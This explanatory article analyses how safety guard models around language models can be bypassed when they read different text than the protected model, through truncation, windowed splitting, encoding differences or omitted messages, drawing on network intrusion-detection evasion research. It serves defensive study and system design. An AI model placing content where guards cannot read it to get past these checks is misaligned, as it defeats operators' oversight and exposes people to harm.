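# Guard model evasion through mismatches in length, splitting and encoding

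## How can a guard model see something different from the model it protects?

A guard model is a classifier that screens the text going into or coming out of a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and allows, blocks or flags it. Companies use guards because training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't always work. The guard is a separate program, usually a much smaller one, and it does not always process the same text as the model it protects. It may cut a long document short, read it in pieces, decode its characters differently, or receive only the last message of a conversation. When the two texts differ, the operator is using a judgment about one text to decide how to handle another. Engineers of network intrusion detection systems, which scan traffic for attacks on its way to a computer, faced the same problem in the late 1990s.

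### Guards before and after the model

In the simplest arrangement, the guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the protected model. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a freely downloadable guard from the company Astroware AI, the guard labels the prompt safe or unsafe and assigns a policy category such as fraud or self-harm. The application then passes the prompt on, blocks it, logs it, or sends it to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. Using a language model as the guard goes back to *Llama Guard* (2023), whose guard takes a written list of risk categories as part of its own prompt and classifies text against it.

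An input guard finishes before the protected model starts writing, so it does not observe the response, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out. That report describes an output guard, which gives each piece of the response a probability of being unsafe as it appears, and the operator can cut the response off midway. Some guards screen both prompts and responses. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an exchange classifier, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to judge a response together with the prompt that produced it.

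### Tokens and context windows

Before the guard or the protected model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. Anthropic's introductory lesson *Tokens* uses the example "The tokenizer rocks." Using one token per character would make 20 tokens. Using one per word would make only 4, but would require an enormous vocabulary. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rarer ones, which makes 5 tokens here. During training, a model learns what the numbers in one particular vocabulary mean, and it cannot change vocabulary afterwards.

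Different models therefore split the same text into tokens differently. In a tutorial from the University of New Mexico, a French sentence asking for a train ticket to Tokyo is 19 tokens for GPT-4 and 15 for GPT-5. The count can change even within one product line. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. These differences usually don't matter, but they mean that the same token limit can fall at different points in a document for two models with different tokenizers.

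Such limits matter because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and everything in the request counts toward it, including the operator's standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, and tool results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

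A guard can have a far shorter context window than the model it protects. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has a window of 512 tokens, so the longest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts would fill about 1,800 such windows. (This pairing is hypothetical and only shows the scale; Meta built the guard for its own Llama models.) Meta advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the segments in parallel. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of many guards, states that any guard built on a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models, can only handle inputs up to its maximum token length.

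### Why guards are small

A guard adds computation to every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers increased computation by 23%, which limited how practical they were to deploy. The same researchers later used two classifiers in a row. A small one checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier roughly three times its size. The small one still accounted for some 77% of the classifiers' total computation because it checked everything. Delay matters too, since a person is waiting for the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one Nvidia H100 chip moderates 64 responses at once.

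This is why Meta's guard has only 86 million or 22 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and *HaloGuard 1.0* has 0.8 or 4 billion. Being small lowers a guard's accuracy on standard tests less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares guards by F1, a score out of 100% that falls both when a classifier misses unsafe text and when it flags harmless text. A guard with 20 billion parameters scored 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation test, while the general-purpose model GPT-5 with reasoning scored 79.8%. On a second test, ToxicChat, the guard scored 79.9% and GPT-5 scored 81.0%.

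These results provide little evidence about long inputs, though. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) observes that developers train and evaluate guards almost exclusively on short text.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many guards compute a score and flag the input if the score is above a threshold. In Meta's example, the harmless text "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 out of 1, so any sensible threshold lets it through. Inputs with intermediate scores are harder, and the operator has to trade off two kinds of error. A false negative is an unsafe input that the guard misses, and a false positive is a harmless input that it flags. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives.

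*ExpGuard* (2026) tested guards on prompts about finance, medicine and law, and its results show how steep the tradeoff can be between catching unsafe prompts and flagging harmless ones. With the threshold of one guard, Aegis-Guard-D, set so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered it, the guard caught 43.5% of the unsafe ones. The same classifier caught 75.4% on the same prompts when the threshold allowed 5% false positives. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the second setting would interrupt 40,000 more of them.

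The choice of labels can also act as a threshold. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in a strict setting, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose one, which treats it as safe. On their shortest inputs, one model flagged 87.9% of unsafe texts and passed 84.8% of safe ones in the strict setting, and flagged 56.5% and passed 96.4% in the loose one. A recall figure is therefore nearly useless without its false positive rate, since a guard that blocks everything has perfect recall.

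Operators sometimes accept many false positives on purpose. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign, as a "safety margin" against missing harmful ones. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer such switches on biology questions.

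### The same-view argument

Better rules, better training and a well-chosen threshold all help a guard model classify the text it receives more accurately, but they cannot help with text that never reaches it.

Let x be a request, meaning everything that a user or an application submits, including the earlier conversation and any documents. The guard view, g(x), is the text the guard processes, and the model view, m(x), is the text the protected model processes. The guard is a function G that turns a text into a verdict, so its verdict on the request is G(g(x)). A view mismatch is any difference between g(x) and m(x).

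One guard can read the same input in more than one way. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard that, for speed, reads a single window of text while the user waits. Separately, it slides that window along inputs of any length without delaying the answer. Both modes use the same classifier G but a different function g, so their verdicts may differ on a long request.

For example, a school kitchen might have to keep peanuts out of its food. A guard screens each recipe before an assistant turns it into a shopping list. The guard reads only the first page, but the assistant reads the whole recipe. Two biscuit recipes have identical first pages, but on the second page, one calls for icing sugar and the other for chopped peanuts.

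If we call the first recipe x and the second x′, then g(x) = g(x′), so G(g(x)) = G(g(x′)) and the guard gives both recipes the same verdict. If it passes both, it lets the peanuts through, and if it blocks both, it rejects a harmless recipe. One of the two verdicts is therefore wrong, however good G is at recognising peanuts.

Moving the threshold changes which recipe the guard gets wrong. Randomness does not help either. If the guard blocks this first page with probability p, it errs on the harmless recipe with probability p and on the harmful one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. More training data does not remove the problem. If a fraction q of all recipes with this first page contains peanuts, no guard can have an error rate on those recipes below the smaller of q and 1 − q. When peanuts are rare, passing every such recipe produces the fewest errors, and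 training that rewards accuracy will push the guard toward doing that. The average error rate will then be very low, but someone who wants to get past the guard can choose the rare case every time.

By the same argument, a mismatch does no damage as long as every harmful request looks different to the guard from every harmless one. For example, a guard that converts its text to lower case has a different view from the model, but a recipe with peanuts still looks different from one without. The model's view matters as much as the guard's. If the assistant also received only the first page, the peanuts on the second would never reach the shopping list. An operator can therefore repair a mismatch by showing the guard more or by giving the model less. The guard's limit comes from missing information alone and does not depend on the formal results about what filters can compute.

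### Four sources of mismatch

In deployed systems the views come apart in four main ways.

1. Length: the request exceeds what the guard can read, and truncation discards the part beyond the limit while the protected model still processes it.
2. Splitting: the guard reads a long request as separate windows, so that no single verdict rests on passages that lie far apart and only make sense together.
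3. Encoding: the same characters reach the guard and the protected model as different text, because the two systems clean up, decode or tokenize them differently.
4. Selection of messages: the guard receives only some of the messages, documents or tool results from which the protected model works.

### Missing evidence and underweighted evidence

A guard can also fail on text that it has in full. The two failures look alike from outside, since in both the guard labels an unsafe request "safe". To distinguish them, we can ask whether a perfect judge, given only g(x), could have reached the right verdict. If not, the evidence is missing from the guard view, the same-view argument applies, and the only fix is to change a view. If so, the guard gives the evidence too little weight, which better training or a different way of presenting the text may fix.

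Chen and colleagues placed short unsafe passages inside long harmless text, and six guards flagged 47.8% of the inputs. When the researchers left only the unsafe passage visible, recall rose to 70.2%, so the surrounding text had kept the guards from flagging some passages they could recognise. When the researchers instead kept an equal amount of the harmless text, recall fell to 24.0%, and the remaining flags cannot have been responses to the unsafe passage because it was gone. Both altered inputs were equally short, so the difference in recall between them came from the presence of the unsafe passage and not from the shortening.

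A guard can also underweight part of its input for reasons other than length. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that an output guard trained on conventionally arranged data learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response it was supposed to judge. In tests on matched pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

### Misleading the guard and persuading the model

Both failures concern the guard and are distinct from persuading the protected model to misbehave. Meta defines jailbreaks as malicious instructions meant to override a model's built-in safety features, and prompt injections as inputs that use untrusted third-party text to make a model carry out instructions its operator never intended. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both target how the model behaves when it processes m(x). A view mismatch requires no change in that behaviour, so the model may respond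 to a request just as it would with no guard present.

Developers treat the guard model and the model it protects as separate layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and later analysis of misuse. The Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure measures only the trained refusals. Anthropic has released one underlying model in two forms. The public received Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5 with fewer.

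A harmful request succeeds only if the guards let it through and the model complies. If these failures were independent, a guard that misses one harmful request in ten and a model that answers one in ten would together let through one in a hundred. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they are. The study tested four guards on 647 harmful requests, each written in three degrees of bluntness with the same intent, and set each guard's threshold to give 1% false positives on ordinary conversations. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions but only 15% of the mildest, which the protected model answered most often. Of the mild requests that the model answered, the best guard missed about four in nine, and the worst missed more than nine in ten.

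## What did network intrusion detection learn about the same problem?

Like a guard model, a network intrusion detection system has to judge its own copy of data that another machine will process. Since 1998, researchers have worked out why the two machines' copies differ and tried several fixes. Measurements from 2025 show how well some of those fixes still work.

### Packets, fragments and reassembly

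Most commercial intrusion detection systems of the 1990s were monitors that copied all the traffic on a network link and searched the copies for strings typical of known attacks. One such string was "phf", the name of a script on some web servers that intruders used to break in.

The search is harder because a message can travel in several pieces. The internet carries data in packets, small blocks with a header that gives the destination and some handling instructions. TCP, the protocol beneath web pages and much else, numbers the data in each packet so that the receiving computer, or host, can put it back in order if packets arrive out of sequence. IP, the protocol below TCP, lets a router cut a packet into fragments when the next link cannot carry it whole. Each fragment has an offset, a number that marks where its data belongs in the original packet. The host rebuilds the data from these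 pieces in a process called reassembly.

A monitor has to perform the same reassembly on its own copies of the packets. Otherwise it can miss "phf" when "ph" arrives in one piece and "f" in the next, because neither piece matches on its own. When a host misses a packet, the sender transmits it again, but a passive monitor takes no part in the exchange and cannot request retransmission of a packet it missed.

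### Insertion and evasion

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed how a monitor and a host can reassemble different data from the same traffic. In their toy example, a monitor searches for the string ATTACK, and the sender puts each letter in its own packet.

Suppose the sender adds a packet containing an X, which the monitor accepts and the host rejects. The host reassembles ATTACK, but the monitor reassembles ATXTACK, which does not match, so it raises no alarm. Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. In evasion, the host accepts a packet containing one of the A's but the monitor rejects it, so the monitor reassembles ATTCK.

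In the notation for guards, insertion puts something into g(x) that m(x) lacks, and evasion leaves something out of g(x) that m(x) contains. A guard that truncates long documents is open to evasion in this sense, and so is a web application firewall that limits how much of a request it inspects. An application that removes text after the guard has read it makes insertion possible.

Insertion happens when the monitor is less strict than the host about what counts as a valid packet, and evasion happens when it is stricter. Tightening the monitor's rules therefore reduces insertion but makes evasion easier. Preventing both requires the monitor to agree exactly with the host about which packets are valid, which is much harder than writing careful rules.

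Many disagreements are plain bugs. For example, most hosts discard a packet whose checksum, a number computed from its contents, is wrong. A monitor that skips this check accepts data that hardly any host will use, and its maker can fix the bug by adding the check.

Other disagreements between the monitor and the host remain however careful the programmer is. A host that has run out of memory drops packets, and the monitor cannot easily detect this. Two fragments may also overlap, so that both supply data for the same positions. In Ptacek and Newsham's example, one set of overlapping fragments becomes ATTACH on most operating systems of the time and ATTACK on Windows NT and Solaris. A monitor could have every fragment and still be unable to determine which word the host received.

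Here the monitor has all the data but lacks the rule the host uses to combine it, whereas in the biscuit recipe case the guard never received the second page. Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous when the monitor cannot resolve it "without a secondary source of information", such as a list of which operating system each host runs.

### Denial of service

An attacker can also leave the data alone and exhaust the monitor's resources until it stops inspecting. A monitor needs processor time to match each fragment with its neighbours, memory to hold incomplete packets and open connections, and disk space for its logs. It does this work for every host on the network, while each host handles only its own traffic, so the monitor tends to run short first. *SurgeProtector* (Atre, Sadok and colleagues, 2022) describes a class of attacks in which a small amount of traffic causes so much work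 that the target drops packets from innocent users.

The effect of a crash depends on where the monitor sits. A passive monitor receives only copies of the traffic, so if it crashes, the traffic still reaches the hosts, unexamined. In firewall terms, the monitor is fail-open. A good firewall is fail-closed, because it sits in the path of the traffic and nothing gets through if it crashes. An input guard is usually in the path too, since the application waits for its result. Its operator, unlike that of a passive monitor, can therefore choose what happens when the guard runs out of time or memory.

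Stopping traffic also carries a risk. In 1998, some monitors could react to an alarm by blocking the sender's address at the router, but anyone can forge that address on many kinds of packet. An attacker could fake an attack from the servers that translate internet names into addresses, and the monitor would then cut its own network off from them. Ptacek and Newsham warned operators not to let their systems react automatically to arbitrary attacks.

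### How four commercial monitors fared

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR (a general monitoring engine that customers could program for intrusion detection). They wrote 27 tests around a web request containing "phf", most with some irregularity in the packets. They addressed every packet to a real computer running the FreeBSD 2.2 operating system, which printed whatever its network software reassembled, so they could see whether the request had arrived. The correct result was an alarm in 20 tests and silence in the other seven, because in those the request never reached the computer in usable form.

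All four products raised an alarm in the two baseline tests, where the request arrived in order. None did in any of the fragmentation tests the researchers could run, even when the fragments were complete and in order.

The researchers confirmed in a separate check that NFR could reassemble a fragmented packet, but it still failed to find the string in a TCP stream that arrived in fragments. Later accounts often leave out this check and report that none of the four products could reassemble fragments correctly. RealSecure's playback feature, which showed administrators a connection as it happened, checked packets less carefully than the component that searched for attacks, so the two could interpret the same traffic differently.

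In the insertion tests, RealSecure and NFR accepted data from packets with bad checksums or a missing flag, and raised alarms about requests that the host had rejected. SessionWall-3, the strictest monitor, passed all three of these tests, but its strictness left it open to evasion. It missed a request sent in the opening packet of a connection, although the host accepted the request and the other two products caught it.

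These results show that products on sale had these weaknesses, but they can't be used to rank the products. All seven fragmentation tests depend on the same capability, and Ptacek and Newsham could run only some of the tests on NetRanger, which they reached over the internet at an organisation that already used it. They caution against treating the number of failures as a score. They were more troubled that some of the conditions they tested, such as packets arriving out of order, occur in ordinary traffic, so even modest testing by the manufacturers would have exposed the faults.

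### Why a better monitor is not enough

Better testing would have caught the bugs. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, addressed the ambiguities that would remain. Handley and colleagues trace them to three sources:

- **Incomplete analysis by the monitor.** It may not reassemble fragments at all, or may do so only when they arrive in order.
- **Hosts that behave differently.** Protocol specifications are often vague about rare or faulty conditions, and operating systems fill the gaps in different ways.
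- **Unknown network topology.** Each packet has a hop count, which every router lowers by one, and a router discards a packet whose count has run out. A packet may have enough hops left to pass the monitor and too few to reach the host.

A careful programmer can complete the monitor's analysis, but care alone will not reveal how a particular host treats conflicting data or how many routers lie in front of it. An attacker may be able to learn both by sending the host test packets and observing its replies.

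Each source has a counterpart among guards. Truncating the input is a form of incomplete analysis. Two tokenizers that split the same text differently resemble two hosts with different software. The application code between the guard and the protected model, which may drop or add messages, corresponds to the unknown routers.

Handley and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough to raise an alarm whenever traffic is odd enough to be ambiguous. Such an alarm would indicate only that some attack might be in progress, not which one. Many of the alarms would also be false, because real networks carry a good deal of strange but harmless traffic, including conflicting retransmissions and overlapping fragments.

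### Traffic normalization

Handley and colleagues propose changing the traffic rather than the monitor. Their traffic normalizer is a device that intercepts all traffic entering a site before it reaches the monitor or the hosts. It rewrites ambiguous traffic so that it can be interpreted in only one way.

For example, suppose that a sender transmits two versions of the same four letters. The candidates are "r" or "n" for the first position, "o" or "i" for the second, "o" or "c" for the third, and "t" or "e" for the fourth. A host might reassemble "root", the name of the most powerful account on a Unix computer, or "nice", or some mixture of the two. The normalizer deals with this as follows:

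1. It forwards the first letter to arrive for each position and keeps a copy until the host has acknowledged it.
2. When a second packet arrives for the same position, it compares the new letter with its copy.
3. If the letters differ, it replaces the new letter with the old one before forwarding the packet.
4. The monitor and the host, which both lie beyond the normalizer, therefore receive the same letter whichever packet they use.

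In the paper's example, the result is "noct", which is neither word. The inspection still works, because the monitor's verdict applies to the host's data as long as both machines receive the same letters. The normalizer therefore does not have to work out what the sender meant.

To remove other ambiguities, the normalizer can hold a packet's fragments until all have arrived and then forward the reassembled packet. It can also raise a low hop count so that a packet that gets past the monitor also reaches the host. Handley and colleagues looked for such ambiguities by going through each protocol's header field by field, and arrived at more than 70 normalizations. Some of these block no known attack, but the researchers included them because they might also stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

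Handley and colleagues wrote a fairly complete normalizer, called norm, in about 4,800 lines of C. It processed 100,000 packets a second in a test that copied traffic from one area of memory to another. They estimated from this that a version built into the operating system's kernel could keep up with a 100-megabit-per-second link in both directions on ordinary PC hardware, even during a flood of small packets. The estimate is plausible but indirect, because the test did not include moving packets on and off a live network.

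### What a normalizer costs

A normalizer has to store data about connections and incomplete packets, so attackers can try to exhaust its memory. Handley and colleagues point out that it is better placed to survive this than a passive monitor, because it stands in the path of the traffic and can fail closed. When memory runs low, it can also drop connections that make no progress and keep those that do. Attackers would struggle to fake many active connections without help from a machine inside the site. But they could also trigger these drops to cut off legitimate users, so a designer has to consider how much damage that could do.

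When the normalizer restarts, it loses its record of open connections and cannot easily distinguish them from bogus traffic. Ending every connection it does not recognise would interrupt legitimate users, but accepting them all would let an attacker flood it with fake ones. Restarts are unavoidable, if only because administrators have to update software, and an attacker can keep a connection open until one occurs. Overloading the normalizer's processor is less serious because it slows traffic without letting ambiguities through.

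Rewriting packets can also disrupt legitimate uses of the protocol. A packet with a low hop count is legal, and the diagnostic program traceroute sends such packets on purpose, using the places where they expire to discover the route to a destination. Raising the hop count breaks traceroute. Other rewrites slow connections down. Handley and colleagues leave each site to weigh protection against these effects, though they suspect that people undervalue the original behaviour of protocols and give it up too readily.

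Even a thorough normalizer cannot remove every ambiguity. Traffic leaving the site passes the monitor before it reaches the normalizer, so a computer inside can still exploit ambiguities when it attacks one outside. Handley and colleagues also describe an ambiguity in TCP that normalization cannot resolve.

The operator of a guard can use the same design, for example through Unicode normalization, which reduces equivalent encodings of a character to one form. As in the network version, the rewritten copy has to be the one sent on. If the operator rewrites only the guard's copy and sends the original to the protected model, the rewriting itself can create a mismatch.

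### Three ways to leave the traffic alone

A monitor can try to reassemble data exactly as each host does. In 2003, Umesh Shankar and Vern Paxson published a method for this called active mapping. Their system sends test packets to a site's hosts in advance and records how each host behaves and how far away it is. The monitor then looks up each packet's destination and applies that host's rules. Traceroute keeps working because the system doesn't rewrite packets.

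Two widely used monitors, Snort and Suricata, offer a simpler form of target-based reassembly, in which an administrator assigns a reassembly policy to each address. According to *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), the available policies come from tests of operating systems that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007. Keeping the assignments current takes considerable work because a site may have hundreds of hosts, their addresses may change, and several computers with different systems may share one address. In 2001, Handley and colleagues had already doubted that a large site could build such a database, or that a monitor could model every variant of every operating system and application in use.

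The monitor can follow several interpretations at once instead of finding out which is right. Handley and colleagues give the example of a login over Telnet, an old protocol for remote access. Some computers use Backspace to delete a character, and others use Delete. The monitor can keep two records of the session, one for each possibility, and one of them will be correct however long the session lasts. This stops working when every new packet adds another ambiguity. Two candidates for each of n positions give 2ⁿ possible texts. The four letters of the earlier example give 16, and 30 letters would give more than a billion.

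Finally, the inspector can run on the host, after reassembly. This removes the ambiguity completely, because the inspector sees the same data that the host uses. The drawback, according to Handley and colleagues, is that an organisation would have to install and maintain an inspector on every computer, when a few monitors at key points could cover the whole site. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. The drawback matters less there because the operator often has only one model to protect.

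### Snort, Suricata and Zeek in 2025

More than 25 years after the first tests, Aubard and colleagues found no study that had checked whether monitors reassemble overlapping data as operating systems do. They ran this check on Snort, Suricata and Zeek. Zeek applies its own reassembly policy to all hosts. Administrators cannot choose a different one, but they can have Zeek raise an alert when overlaps occur.

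The study's main advance was a complete list of the ways two pieces of data can overlap. Earlier researchers had mostly thought up overlaps by hand. Aubard and colleagues used Allen's interval algebra, which defines 13 possible relations between two intervals, nine of which involve overlap. They sent all nine to recent versions of Windows, Linux and Solaris, and to FreeBSD and OpenBSD, which behaved identically to each other. Each overlapping piece contained a distinct pattern, so the reply showed which data the host had kept. The researchers then sent the same overlaps past the monitors, with an alarm set for each pattern. They assumed that the administrator had chosen the right policy for every host.

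For each monitor and protocol, the table shows in how many of 36 comparisons the monitor's result differed from the host's. The comparisons cover nine overlaps for each of four operating system families. IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer versions of IP.

| Monitor | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 4 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Suricata | 8 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Zeek | 9 of 36 | 28 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

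Target-based reassembly helps. Over the three protocols, Zeek reassembled data differently from the hosts in 48 of 108 comparisons, Suricata in 18 and Snort in 11. For TCP, Zeek keeps whichever data arrived first, as Windows does, so the two matched on every TCP overlap. Zeek's 11 TCP errors all came from comparisons with the other systems.

Not every disagreement hides an attack. Aubard and colleagues use the 1998 terms "evasion" and "insertion" in a slightly different sense. Evasion means that malicious data reaches the host without appearing in the monitor's version, and insertion means that it appears only in the monitor's version. An attacker can use insertion to waste an analyst's time with false alarms or to exploit a flaw in the monitor itself. All of Snort's errors on IPv4 and IPv6 were insertions, so nobody could have used them to get an attack past it. Its one TCP error, which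 concerned Solaris, allowed both insertion and evasion.

Some of the errors arose because the hosts had changed. When Aubard and colleagues repeated the earlier IPv4 test, which combines many overlaps in one sequence, Windows and Linux discarded overlapping fragments that they had once reassembled. They behaved differently when the overlaps arrived one at a time. A policy could therefore be out of date, and could also match a host's behavior for only some arrangements of traffic.

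### Three overlapping pieces

Snort and Suricata store rules for pairs of overlapping pieces and apply them repeatedly when more than two overlap. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is sound, using a purpose-built tool called PYROLYSE. The tool generates the 13 possible arrangements of two pieces and the 409 possible arrangements of three, and places them in different contexts, for instance with another piece arriving before or after them. This gives 10,362 tests for each version of IP and 4,642 for TCP. The tests covered 23 implementations, including operating systems, the three monitors and software for small devices, and found 15 different behaviours for IPv4 and 14 each for IPv6 and TCP.

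The rules that worked for pairs of pieces did not always work for three. In the TCP context for which Novak and Sturges had designed the policies, Snort and Suricata agreed with Windows 11, Debian 12 (a version of Linux) and OpenBSD 7.6 on every pair. With three pieces, Suricata disagreed with these systems on 12, 21 and 30 of the 409 arrangements, respectively, and Snort on 0, 15 and 42.

Aubard and colleagues traced one cause to a memory-saving feature of Linux. When two neighbouring pieces are waiting in memory, Linux may merge them into one. A third piece that would have started at the same point as the second now starts in the middle of the merged piece. Linux has a different rule for that kind of overlap, so a feature unrelated to security changed which data the host kept. Aubard and colleagues wrote algorithms that imitate such mechanisms and tried to predict the results for three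 pieces from those for two. They succeeded completely for 25 of 61 combinations of implementation and protocol.

The same caution applies to guards. Even if an operator confirms that the guard and the protected model handle each of two unusual text features the same way when it occurs alone, they may still disagree when both features occur together.

PYROLYSE also uncovered eight outright errors. In one, Suricata raised no alarm for a pattern it had received, because it left a gap in the reassembled data where the pattern should have been. The developers partly fixed this error, which is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws. The researchers ran all three monitors with their default settings because they thought few administrators would maintain a policy for each host. Snort's default policy is meant for Linux, but with it Snort disagreed with the latest Debian on 66% of the IPv4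 tests.

Aubard and colleagues recommend that a monitor keep its rules for pairs and raise an alert as soon as more than two pieces overlap, rather than imitate hosts ever more closely. Handley and colleagues had judged this approach inadequate in 2001 because harmless traffic can be just as odd. Which side is right today depends on how often such overlaps occur by accident, and the most recent study of this that the PYROLYSE researchers know of is from 2008. The lack of recent data also makes the disagreement counts less useful to an administrator, because they measure how many ways a monitor can go wrong, not how often it does.

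### Where the analogy breaks

In all of these studies, the question of what the host received has a definite answer. A researcher can print the reassembled data, compare it with the monitor's version byte by byte, and count the differences. Protocols also have specifications, and if a specification doesn't cover a case, its maintainers can add a rule. The IPv4 and TCP specifications don't define how to handle conflicting overlaps, and Aubard and colleagues suggest that all operating systems adopt the same rule.

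Such a rule takes effect slowly. Since 2017, the IPv6 specification has required hosts to discard all the fragments of a packet if any of them overlap. Of the 20 IPv6 implementations in the PYROLYSE tests, Aubard and colleagues describe only four as fully compliant, and those four ignored every test, including the ones without an overlap. Most of the others ignored about 80% of the tests but still reassembled some overlapping fragments. The rule does, however, make it possible to identify which implementations are wrong.

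Natural language has no specification that fixes what a text means. If someone asks an assistant for help to "take care of" a neighbour's barking dog, they may mean feeding it or getting rid of it. A guard and the model it protects can interpret the same words differently, and there is no standard for which interpretation is correct. Normalization cannot help, because rewriting the request to have only one meaning would first require working out what it meant, which is the guard's job.

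The network research therefore applies to guards up to the point where text enters each model. An operator who runs both the guard and the protected model can record exactly which characters and tokens each one received and compare them. That operator is in a better position than a network administrator who has to guess how hundreds of hosts will behave.

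## What happens when an input is longer than the guard can read?

Length is the easiest mismatch to detect, because the operator only has to count. Suppose an employee gives an assistant a contract of 10,000 tokens, roughly 40,000 characters of English, and the guard can process 512 tokens at a time. The operator has five options:

1. Reject the contract. No unread text reaches the protected model, but the employee can't use the assistant on a harmless document.
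2. Truncate it for the guard. The check stays fast and nobody gets an extra refusal, but the model still receives the part that the guard never processed.
3. Split it into windows and scan each one. The guard processes every token, at about 20 times the computation of a single window, but no verdict rests on the whole contract.
4. Skip the check. This costs no time and gives no protection.
5. Send it to a larger guard with a longer context window. This takes more time and money, and the operator has to run a second guard.

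### What truncation leaves out

A guard that reads only the first 512 tokens of the 10,000-token contract inspects about 5% of it. Suppose the contract contains one unsafe passage of 100 tokens, equally likely to start anywhere it fits. It can start in 9,901 places, and only 413 of them put the whole passage inside the first 512 tokens. Even a guard that recognised every unsafe passage would therefore receive all of this one only 4.2% of the time. Reading the last 512 tokens instead would leave the same amount of the contract unread.

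Assuming that an unsafe passage falls at a random position is also optimistic, because its writer chooses where to put it. Averages can make the problem hard to see. If 98% of requests fit within the limit, truncation doesn't affect them, and a test set of short prompts will show no loss of recall.

The share of a request that a guard inspects depends on both the guard's input limit and the model's. A guard that reads 65,536 tokens, the current limit of a Google product described below, would cover the whole contract. But if someone filled the 922,000 input tokens that GPT-6 Astra accepts, that guard would cover 7% of the request, barely more than the share of the contract that the small guard covers.

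As with the recipes, truncation doesn't cause this problem if the operator gives the guard and the model it protects the same shortened text. The application has to cut the text before it is tokenized, because the 512th token may fall in different places for two tokenizers. The employee then gets an answer based on about one page of the contract, and the application should tell them so.

### Documented limits in three products

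Llama Prompt Guard 2 can read at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts, but developers have to write the code to do this or find a tool that does.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields service, which checks user prompts and third-party documents for attacks on a language model, rejects inputs that are too long. *Prompt Shields*, Microsoft's current guide, lists text over the length limit as one cause of a "400 Bad Request" error. An earlier Microsoft guide with the same title, written for the service's 2024 preview, sets the limit at 10,000 characters for prompts and 10,000 for documents. TrueFoundry, whose gateway passes requests between applications and AI models, also gives a limit of 10,000 characters per request and notes that longer prompts fail unless the developer splits them. At that limit, the employee's contract would need at least four requests.

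An error from the guard is hard to mistake for a verdict that the input is safe. But the error only stops the guard's check, and the application still decides whether to call the protected model. If the developer's code catches the error and carries on, the protected model receives an input that the guard hasn't checked.

Google changed how it handles text over its limit while raising that limit. Its Model Armor service screens prompts and responses with several filters, including one for prompt injections and jailbreaks. In mid-2025, Google Cloud set that filter's limit at 2,000 tokens and warned that for longer text "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". An application that submitted the 10,000-token contract would have received the same kind of answer as for a one-line question. The table shows how the filter's limit changed after that, using the dates in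 Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* and the limits that applied in November 2026.

| From | Limit for prompt injection and jailbreaks | Result when a longer input produces no match |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | 2,000 tokens | Lower accuracy, no error |
| 28 July 2025 | 10,000 tokens | "Skip" result |
| 25 August 2026 | 65,536 tokens | "Skip" result |

The limit grew about 33-fold in 15 months. It is now 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, and also applies to the filters for harmful content and for child sexual abuse material.

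According to Google Cloud, Model Armor also skips files and images larger than 4 megabytes and checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text. It accepts unlimited text in a real-time streaming mode, in which the application sends the text in pieces. Its context window may still be limited in this mode, because a service can process text of any length while judging only a short stretch at a time.

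### Why "skipped" is a third verdict

When a guard reads only part of an input, the unread part may contain an unsafe passage. Finding no match is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the guard had read the whole input. A match is still about as reliable, because the unread text doesn't change what the guard found.

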